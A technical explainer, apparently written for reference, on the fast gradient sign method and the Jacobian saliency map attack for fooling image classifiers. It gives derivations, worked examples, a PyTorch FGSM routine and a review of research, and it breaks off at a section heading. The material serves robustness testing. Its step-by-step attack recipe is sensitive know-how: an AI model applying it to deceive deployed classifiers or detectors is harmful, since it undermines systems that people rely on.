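# The fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian saliency map attack: generating adversarial examples and choosing their perturbation budget

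## Background: classifiers, input gradients and the size of a change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alter an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier mislabels it. Both start from a correctly labelled input, usually an image, and use derivatives of the classifier's output to choose the changes. FGSM changes every feature (for an image, every pixel value) by a small amount, while JSMA changes a few features by a large amount. The altered input is an adversarial example, the difference between it and the original is the perturbation, and the limit on the perturbation's size is the budget. People generate adversarial examples mostly to test how well a classifier, or a detector placed in front of it, withstands deliberate interference.

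Deliberate evasion of classifiers is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004, and *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, lists a 2007 workshop on the subject. Two papers introduced gradient-based attacks in 2013. In September, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, showed how to alter a malicious sample by gradient descent on a classifier's score while keeping it within a maximum distance of its starting point. In December, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" and used a numerical optimiser to look for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen label. That search was too slow to repeat inside a training loop.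 In December 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, introduced FGSM, which replaced the search with a single gradient calculation. JSMA followed in November 2015, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues.

### Logits, softmax and loss

A classifier takes a list of n numbers, the features, and returns one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

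$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class i. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

A classifier small enough to check by hand will serve for the rest of the section. Its input is an image of four grey pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and it has two classes, A and B, with logits

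$$z_A = -x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad z_B = x_1 + x_3 + x_4.$$

The image x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4) belongs to class A. The classifier outputs logits of 1.6 for A and 1.1 for B, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.62 for A, so it classifies the image correctly.

Probabilities can mislead about how easily a change to the image can alter its label. Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the label of every image the same, but raises the probability of A for this one from 0.62 to 0.99. The second classifier looks far more secure if you read only the probabilities, but exactly the same changes to the image alter the label in both.

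The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. For the four-pixel image it is 0.47.

### The same derivative machinery, pointed at the input

A gradient is the list of a quantity's derivatives with respect to a set of numbers. Each derivative measures how fast the quantity rises as one number increases and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which are the constants inside the classifier (here −1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and some zeros). It keeps the images fixed and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, and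 an untargeted attack moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

For cross-entropy, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient out in terms of the logits. Their formula rearranges to a sum over the wrong classes:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

The input gradient is a sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the direction that raises that class's logit relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's current probability. In the four-pixel classifier, the logits of A and B have gradients (−1, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1). A is the true class and B has probability 0.38, so the input gradient is 0.38 × (2, −2, 1, 1). Brightening pixel 1 or darkening pixel 2 raises the loss fastest, and brightening pixel 3 or 4 raises it half as fast. Training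 uses the gradient with respect to the weights instead. For a linear classifier, the gradient for each class's weights is a multiple of the image, while the input gradient used in an attack is a combination of the weights. Here the gradient with respect to A's weights is −0.38 × (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4), where the vector in parentheses is the image.

A deep network has no such short formula, but calculating the derivatives takes little computation. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, already applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through every layer. Continuing one step past the first layer's weights to the input gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, using just one forward pass and one backward pass.

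A gradient describes only very small changes, and in a deep network the slope can differ a short distance away. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, that a higher loss does not necessarily mean a wrong label. Shifting each of the four pixels by 0.05 in the loss-raising direction raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.60, but the label is still A.

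JSMA uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every feature, while FGSM uses only the gradient of one loss. Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian the forward derivative. With ten classes and 784 pixels, it has 7,840 entries, compared with 784 for the loss gradient. JSMA uses these entries to rank features by how much changing them would favor a chosen class.

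### What counts as success, and what the attacker knows

Croce and Hein define an adversarial example relative to a correctly classified input. It must get a different label, lie within the permitted distance of the original, and be a valid input (no pixel below 0 or above 1). The requirement that the original be correctly classified is easy to forget. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack can "succeed" on the other 20% without changing the input.

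An untargeted attack succeeds if the label becomes anything other than the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the label becomes one particular class that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder. The difficulty depends on which class is chosen, and Carlini and Wagner report targeted results separately for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Targeted success rates are hard to compare without knowing how the class was chosen. Terminology also varies. Papernot and colleagues use "targeted misclassification" for producing any input that gets the chosen label, and "source/target misclassification" for altering a given image so that it gets the chosen label. Most other authors simply call the latter "targeted".

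Both methods assume white-box access because they compute derivatives using the model's internals. NIST defines white-box attacks as ones where the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters, but FGSM and JSMA need only the architecture and the trained weights. People testing their own classifier already have both, and using them makes the test more pessimistic and therefore more useful. An attacker without this access can train a substitute model and generate adversarial examples against it. Those examples often fool the original model too.

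### Three measures of a perturbation

Either of two changes makes the four-pixel classifier output B. One moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the input gradient. The other darkens pixel 2 by 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged. After either change, B's logit is 0.1 higher than A's.

| Change | Altered image | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | (0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
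| Pixel 2 by 0.3 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the first row, that is the square root of 4 × 0.01. L0 is the number of features that changed, regardless of how much. The spread-out change is a third as large as the other by L∞ but four times as large by L0, so which perturbation is smaller depends on the measure.

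FGSM limits L∞, and in this report epsilon (ε) always means that limit, the most that any one feature may change. JSMA limits L0, which it expresses as distortion, the percentage of features changed (100% in the first row of the table, 25% in the second). Papernot and colleagues also write distortion as ε, so a setting copied from one paper into another may mean something different. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes, so a count of features can be up to three times as high as theirs. They also say that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly, and decline to say which is best.

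### The images, and the distribution behind them

Research on adversarial examples often uses three labelled image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes, each image having 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 features. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 features. ImageNet contains larger photographs, in 1,000 classes in the version that most papers use. At the common crop of 224 × 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 150,528 features. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest change an 8-bit file can store is therefore 1/255, or about 0.004. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known ImageNet classifier mislabel images with changes this small, altering only the lowest-order bit of each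 pixel.

Any such collection is drawn from a distribution, in which some inputs are common, others rare and most practically impossible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution over pairs of an input and its label, and define the aim of ordinary training as a low expected loss under $\mathcal{D}$. The benign distribution is $\mathcal{D}$ restricted to the inputs, and it describes what the classifier would receive if nobody interfered. Running FGSM at a fixed ε on every input produces another distribution, which is different for each ε.

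No formula for the benign distribution gives the probability that 784 particular grey values come from a person writing a digit. Researchers have only a sample of 70,000 scanned digits, and every claim about "benign data" is a claim about some such sample. Biggio and colleagues fitted a density estimate to their sample to steer their attack towards regions full of legitimate examples, but they warned that a finite and possibly small training set gives little evidence about the regions in between. Detection methods also rely on samples. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the defender a reference set of clean images and a batch of incoming ones, and ask whether both came from the same source. They acknowledge that a harmless shift, with no attacker involved, can also trigger the alarm.

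In work on FGSM and JSMA, "benign" means unaltered, whereas malware and spam researchers often use it for the harmless class, as opposed to the malicious one. An ordinary virus that nobody has modified to evade a scanner is therefore benign data for that scanner in the first sense, even though the file is malicious.

### Where the two methods stand now

The standard tests of a classifier's robustness are projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, rather than FGSM or the Jacobian saliency map attack. PGD, which Mądry and colleagues made standard, takes many small gradient steps and after each one pulls the input back inside the same budget. FGSM is PGD with a single step. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks in sequence with no settings to tune: two improved versions of PGD, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and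 Hein proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence. They tried it on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them it brought accuracy under attack more than ten percentage points below the reported figure.

Work from 2026 keeps to this division. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, treats PGD as the standard tool and FGSM as a method that needs little compute but tends to underestimate the worst case. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls FGSM a foundation for testing but generates its adversarial samples mainly with PGD because PGD attacks are stronger. RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness, uses AutoAttack, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

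FGSM is still used where speed and simplicity matter more than strength. It takes so little compute that researchers can run it as a baseline at dozens of budgets. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for example, plots accuracy under both FGSM and PGD at 41 values of ε on MNIST. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses FGSM for teaching, in a comparison with PGD designed for students to reproduce. FGSM also serves as a quick check in larger audits. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) made it one of four parts of a security score for medical prediction models and had AI agents write the tests from a written specification. Two of the three agents completed all 18 of their runs. The hardened models in that audit were trained on data that included FGSM examples, a use Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind from the start.

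These uses are sound as long as a successful FGSM attack is taken only as proof that the classifier is fragile at that budget. A classifier that survives FGSM may still break under PGD, so surviving does not prove robustness.

JSMA appears less often in recent evaluations, and neither the prototype-classifier study nor Eniolade's audit includes it. It is still the standard example of an attack that limits how many features change. PGD and AutoAttack, in their usual forms, limit the L∞ or L2 norm of the change instead.

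## Generating examples with the fast gradient sign method

Ideally, an attacker would find the perturbation η that raises the loss most without changing any feature by more than ε. An exact search is far too slow for most deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the input x, which gives a simpler problem with a one-line exact solution.

### Deriving the step

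Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, calculated at x with the true label. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \eta, \qquad g \cdot \eta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\eta_i.$$

L(x) does not depend on η, so the attacker only has to make g·η as large as possible while keeping every $|\eta_i|$ at or below ε. Each $\eta_i$ appears in just one term of the sum, and the limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$, which gives

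$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert_1.$$

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so multiplying each component of the gradient by its sign gives the component's absolute value. The sum of these absolute values is the L1 norm of the gradient, $\lVert g \rVert_1$. Under the linear approximation, FGSM therefore raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm.

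The sizes of the derivatives affect the predicted increase but not the perturbation. A pixel with a derivative of 0.001 moves as far as a pixel with a derivative of 5, because an L∞ limit caps each pixel's change separately. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for finding the best step under other limits. Under an L2 limit, for instance, the best step points along the gradient, and the predicted increase is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

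Scaling the raw gradient until its largest entry equals ε satisfies the same L∞ limit as the sign step, but usually only one feature gets the full change. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, tested both steps on small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. At ε = 8/255, the sign step cut an undefended network's accuracy from 0.893 to 0.661, while the scaled gradient cut it only to 0.838. The sign perturbations had about four times the L2 norm. They call the scaled gradient the "L∞-bounded" attack, a name that elsewhere usually covers FGSM and PGD, so comparing robustness figures requires checking which step produced them.

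### A worked example

Logistic regression is a two-class classifier that computes a single score, z = w·x. It outputs the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the positive class, so it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. With weights w = (1, −2, 3, −1) and input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the score is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the probability is 0.60. The true class of x is positive, so the classifier is right.

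For a positive example the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and its gradient is −w times the probability of the wrong class, here −0.40w. With ε = 0.1, FGSM makes these changes:

| Feature | Weight | Original | Gradient of the loss | Change | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.4 | +0.80 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.1 | 0.3 |

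The new score is 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the label flips. The score has fallen by 0.7, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights, 7. The score reaches zero when ε is 0.4/7, or about 0.057, and any larger ε changes the label. For any linear classifier, this threshold is the absolute value of the score divided by the L1 norm of the weights.

The linear approximation slightly underestimates the increase in loss even here. It predicts 0.1 × 2.81 = 0.28, but the loss rises by 0.34, from 0.51 to 0.85, because it gets steeper as the score falls. The direction is still the best possible one, because the loss depends on the input only through the score, which is linear, and no other perturbation within the limit lowers the score further. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues describe FGSM as exact for logistic regression. They trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and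 FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Why many features help the attacker

Suppose a linear classifier has n weights with average absolute value m. Their L1 norm is mn, so FGSM moves the score by εmn. Changing every feature by ε with randomly chosen signs typically moves the score by only about εm√n, because the contributions mostly cancel (the change is a little larger if the weights differ a lot in size). With 784 features, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the score by 7.84 and random signs move it by about 0.28. The ratio is √n, which is 28 for an MNIST image and 388 for an ImageNet image.

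In the four-feature example, the ratio is small, and 3 of the 16 possible sign patterns flip the label. With hundreds of features, a random pattern almost never matches the weights closely enough to do so. This is also why training on random noise is a poor defense against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without the noise.

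A recent comparison on a different kind of classifier found the same advantage. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sets FGSM against random perturbations of the same inputs, in models that are part classical and part quantum. FGSM succeeded more often by a large factor, and the factor was largest at the smallest budgets. The models' margins mattered too. One model that kept its inputs far from the decision boundary needed an ε of about 0.5 before FGSM succeeded roughly as often as it did at 0.05 on a model with narrow margins. (The ε there limits changes to rotation angles, so the numbers do not carry over to pixels.)

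### The procedure, in order

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), an official tutorial for the deep learning library PyTorch, runs FGSM against a small convolutional network on MNIST. The steps below follow that tutorial, with some additions.

1. Fix the input scale. Decide what ε refers to, normally pixel values from 0 to 1, and treat any normalisation as part of the classifier. Inkawhich's network takes pixels minus 0.1307, divided by 0.3081. Adding ε after that step would change the actual pixels by only 0.31ε.
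2. Switch the classifier to evaluation mode. In training mode, a technique called dropout disables random units, and batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. The gradient would then belong to a different function from the one under test.
3. Take the true label, and set aside any input that the classifier already gets wrong.
4. Run the input through the classifier, calculate the cross-entropy loss and backpropagate it to the input. Libraries normally track derivatives for the weights only, so the code has to request them for the input. Averaging the loss over a batch shrinks every image's gradient but leaves the signs alone.
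5. Take the sign of each derivative, multiply by ε and add the result to the input.
6. Clip every feature to its valid range.
7. Classify the altered input again and record the new label. FGSM does not check whether it has worked. If the examples will end up in 8-bit image files, round them before this check, because rounding can undo a small change.

In code, with normalisation inside the function so that the derivatives refer to pixels:

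```python
def fgsm(model, pixels, labels, eps, mean, std):
    model.eval()
    pixels = pixels.clone().detach().requires_grad_(True)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model((pixels - mean) / std), labels)
    g = torch.autograd.grad(loss, pixels)[0]
    altered = (pixels + eps * g.sign()).clamp(0, 1).detach()
    with torch.no_grad():
        new_labels = model((altered - mean) / std).argmax(1)
    return altered, new_labels
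```

The derivation still holds with clipping because, under the linear approximation, each feature has its own best value, which is now the furthest point in the direction of the sign that both ε and the valid range allow. But clipping can shrink the perturbation considerably. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so a negative step leaves them unchanged. Ismalej and colleagues measured their perturbations after clipping. At ε = 8/255, the absolute changes to an image added up to 14.3 on average, about 42% less than the 24.6 that would result from moving all 784 pixels by the full ε. A prediction of the loss increase should therefore add up each derivative times the actual change in its pixel, instead of multiplying ε by the full L1 norm.

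### Aiming at a chosen class

For a targeted attack, use the target class t as the label and subtract the step instead of adding it:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big).$$

The targeted step lowers the loss for the target class, which raises that class's probability. It is identical to the untargeted step when there are only two classes, but usually differs when there are more. The untargeted gradient gives most weight to whichever wrong class is already most likely. For a confident classifier, the targeted gradient points almost entirely towards raising the target's logit relative to the true class's, even if a third class would be easier to reach.

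A single gradient step often fails to reach a difficult target class. Goodfellow and colleagues tried single steps towards each CIFAR-10 class, starting from random noise instead of photographs. The step always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and the average over all ten classes was 75.3%. They expected lower success on datasets with more classes, since a step towards one class is then more likely to also raise the probability of another.

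### When the gradient is zero

FGSM leaves a feature unchanged when its derivative is exactly zero. This is harmless if the feature has no effect on the output, but if the whole gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original input, and the classifier appears to have resisted an attack even though its input didn't change. This can happen when the classifier's probability for the true class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss and its derivatives to zero. The problem is more basic for decision trees, because their output is constant within each region of the input space, which makes the derivative zero almost everywhere.

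Near-zero derivatives can be worse than exact zeros because the sign function turns a rounding error into a full step of ε. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes this problem in ZOO, an attack that estimates derivatives by changing one feature at a time and then takes a sign step. On XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, the estimates were close to zero and the sign step was effectively random noise. Counting the zero and near-zero derivatives is worthwhile before drawing conclusions from a failed attack.

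### What the method achieved in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these error rates on FGSM examples:

| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The confidence figures attracted as much interest as the error rates, because the two networks were more than 96% confident on average while getting most of the images wrong.

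The two values of ε are on different scales. MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, and the digits are close to pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after a change of 0.25 per pixel. Preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 images a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range. The best-known example from the same work, a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet relabelled as a gibbon, used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image on that network's input scale.

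These figures make poor benchmarks because the error rate at a given ε depends heavily on the network. Inkawhich's convolutional network misclassified 67.5% of MNIST images at ε = 0.25, well below either of the 2014 figures, and 9.4% at ε = 0.1. The undefended networks that Ismalej and colleagues trained on 1,000 images were already wrong 96% of the time at an ε of about 0.125.

### The claim that networks are too linear

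In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that extreme nonlinearity caused adversarial examples, which might lie in tiny pockets of very low probability, scattered through the input space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity was enough to cause them, since the εmn calculation above shows that a purely linear classifier with enough inputs is already vulnerable. Researchers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. One example is the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A perturbation designed for a linear model should therefore damage a deep network as well, and FGSM showed that it does.

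They had other evidence besides the error rates. When they moved an image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits followed a few straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, the labels would have flickered. They also tested radial basis function networks, which are very unlike linear models because they respond strongly only near particular points in the input space. These networks still had a 55.4% error rate at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, but their confidence when wrong was just 1.2%. The linear view would also explain why different models make the same mistakes, since models that all resemble the linear classifier for the same data should fail in the same direction. When a maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3%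 for the maxout and radial basis function networks.

The evidence for other explanations of adversarial examples was weaker. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed to fool all of it, so averaging out the quirks of single models did not help much. A model trained to represent the distribution of the images as well as their labels had a 97.5% error rate on adversarial examples.

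This shows that the gradient at the image is a useful guide for some distance, but not that linearity causes the vulnerability. Critics have challenged the linearity explanation on this point.

### Linear classifiers that resist, and boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first objected to the argument from dimension. The change in the score grows with the number of features, but so does the score itself, so their ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of features by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of test images was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both equal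 a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues seem to contradict this. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side and found that the gradient's L1 norm, and with it the networks' vulnerability, grew with the square root of the number of features, n. Both results can hold because the effect of extra pixels depends on the weights. If the weights follow the pattern that separates the classes, as in Tanay and Griffin's classifier, every extra pixel adds to the score, and the ratio of the attacker's effect to the score stays the same. If the weights are random, as they are before training, the extra pixels' contributions to the score mostly cancel, but an attacker can still change every pixel in the direction that shifts the score. The usual starting weights shrink as 1/√n, so the score stays about the same size while the attacker's effect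 grows as √n. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to n because they left out this shrinkage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found the √n growth in trained networks, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as they trained the networks more heavily on attacked images.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity alone is not enough to produce them. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change the predicted label, an attacker has to turn the right half at least mid-grey, and a person would then also see an image halfway between the classes.

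They proposed that vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on the angle of the decision boundary. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data barely vary without changing many labels, and this can bring it very close to every image. For example, suppose one feature is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a second feature stays within 0.001 of zero in both. The linear scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ both classify all the data correctly, but changing the label of the point (1, 0) takes an ε of 1 with the first score and only 1/101 with the second.

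In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, regularisation, any penalty that discourages extreme weights, controls how much the decision boundary tilts. When they trained a strongly regularised classifier on the 3s and 7s, its weight vector was almost parallel to the difference between the average 7 and the average 3. A perturbation large enough to fool it was visible and looked vaguely like that difference. With weak regularisation, the weight vector was almost perpendicular to this difference, the classifier overfitted, and much smaller perturbations, which looked like random noise, could fool it. These smaller perturbations resemble the ones that fool deep networks on ImageNet. Tanay and Griffin suggest that something similar happens in deep networks, but they only show it for linear classifiers.

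Boundary tilting is consistent with the FGSM formula. A tilted boundary has large weights in directions where the data vary little, so the weights have a large L1 norm relative to the scores, and FGSM needs only a small ε. Tilting explains how a classifier can acquire such weights, which linearity alone does not.

### Counting the bends along the way

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to compute every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another. They applied this method to the line from an image to its FGSM example. If the network were linear around the image, the line would stay in a single region.

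The line from an image to its FGSM example crossed many of the network's linear regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of normally trained networks, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36, but for a quarter of the lines it was 0.99 or less. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

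They also acknowledge that the explanation does not need strict linearity, since a network could cross many regions while its gradient hardly changes. So they compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line, and found an average error above 250%. This is a more serious problem than the number of crossings. But the error includes changes in the gradient's length as well as its direction, and FGSM depends only on direction. If the gradient tripled in length and kept its direction, the error would be 200%, or 67% if measured against the new length, and FGSM would still take the best possible step.

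Their last result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that networks are "too linear". Networks trained with other methods to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in input, so the more robust networks were also more linear.

### What survives

The idea that many small changes add up when their signs match the gradient's has held up well, and so has the use of the gradient's L1 norm to measure vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked them with PGD at an ε of 0.5% of the pixel range. Across training methods, the average size of the loss gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly. At budgets that small, the first-order approximation explains most of the attack's effect.

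*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that most untrained two-layer networks with random weights behave almost linearly over very large regions, so one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends this to deeper networks by showing that the gradient is large and barely changes in a wide ball around the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that this approximate linearity explains why a method as crude as FGSM finds adversarial examples so easily, whereas purely geometric arguments about high-dimensional space can explain only why such examples are common.

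Training can destroy that linearity. If a network were linear across the whole budget, FGSM's single step would already be the best one and iterated attacks would gain nothing. But PGD does beat FGSM, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use as an argument against the linear explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. In *SORA* (2026), a network trained on FGSM examples classified 91.33% of inputs correctly under FGSM at 5/255 and 0.04% under PGD.

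Salvatore and his co-authors say that researchers still don't agree on how to explain adversarial examples. They propose an explanation based on dimension, though in a different sense from Goodfellow's. They estimated the number of independent directions in which inputs can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 to 20 for real images of that class. If a class fills nearly the whole input space, every image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust.

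One can check how accurate the linear approximation is for a particular classifier and budget without settling this debate. The check uses the gap between the true class's logit and the logit of the class that replaced it. The predicted change in this gap is the sum, over all pixels, of the gap's derivative at the original image times the pixel's actual change. Comparing this prediction with the actual change in the gap shows how accurate the approximation is. Logits are better than the loss for this, because the loss curves even when the classifier is linear. In the logistic example, the score falls by exactly the predicted 0.7.

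## Generating examples with the Jacobian saliency map attack

FGSM ignores the sizes of the derivatives because an L∞ limit lets every feature move equally far. JSMA instead limits the number of features changed, and each chosen feature can move as far as its valid range allows. The attacker therefore needs the sizes of the derivatives to choose which features to change. JSMA scores the features, changes the best two, and recalculates the scores before choosing again. The original attack is targeted, and t below is the class the attacker wants the model to predict.

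### The Jacobian and the loss gradient

The Jacobian has a row for each class and a column for each feature. For the four-pixel classifier, the Jacobian of the logits is:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, use the chain rule to show that every loss gradient contains the Jacobian as a factor. For cross-entropy, the loss gradient is a sum of the Jacobian's rows, weighted according to the model's current probabilities. JSMA keeps the target class's row separate from the others, whereas the summed gradient doesn't show whether brightening a pixel raises the loss by favouring a 3 or an 8.

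Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian forwards, differentiating each layer with respect to the input until they reach the output, so they call it the "forward derivative". Running backpropagation once for each class gives the same numbers. They demonstrate it on a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs after rounding. The network outputs 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), although the right answer at both points is 0. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply near these points and is small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change to the input will greatly change the output.

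### Scoring a single feature

Two numbers describe what happens when feature i increases:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

α is the rate at which the target's output rises, and β is the combined rate for all the other classes. The saliency map for an attack that increases features is

$$S_i = \max(\alpha_i,\,0) \times \max(-\beta_i,\,0).$$

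If the attack increases features, a feature scores zero when increasing it would lower the target's output (α is negative) or raise the sum of the other outputs (β is positive). Otherwise, its score is α|β|. If the attack decreases features, a feature scores zero when α is positive or β is negative, and its score is otherwise |α|β.

With B as the target in the four-pixel example, α = (1, 0, 1, 1) and β = (−1, 2, 0, 0), so the scores for increasing each pixel are (1, 0, 0, 0). Raising pixel 1 from 0.2 to 1 lowers A's logit from 1.6 to 0.8 and raises B's from 1.1 to 1.9, so changing one pixel is enough to make the model predict B.

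In this example, the product also gives useful pixels a score of zero. Pixels 3 and 4 score zero because they don't affect A, even though brightening them raises the output for B. When the attack decreases pixel values, every pixel scores zero, so the attack has none to choose, although darkening pixel 2 by 0.3 would change the label. A feature must both raise the target and lower the other classes to score above zero, whereas Papernot and colleagues describe high scores as marking features that do either or both.

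### Why the search uses pairs

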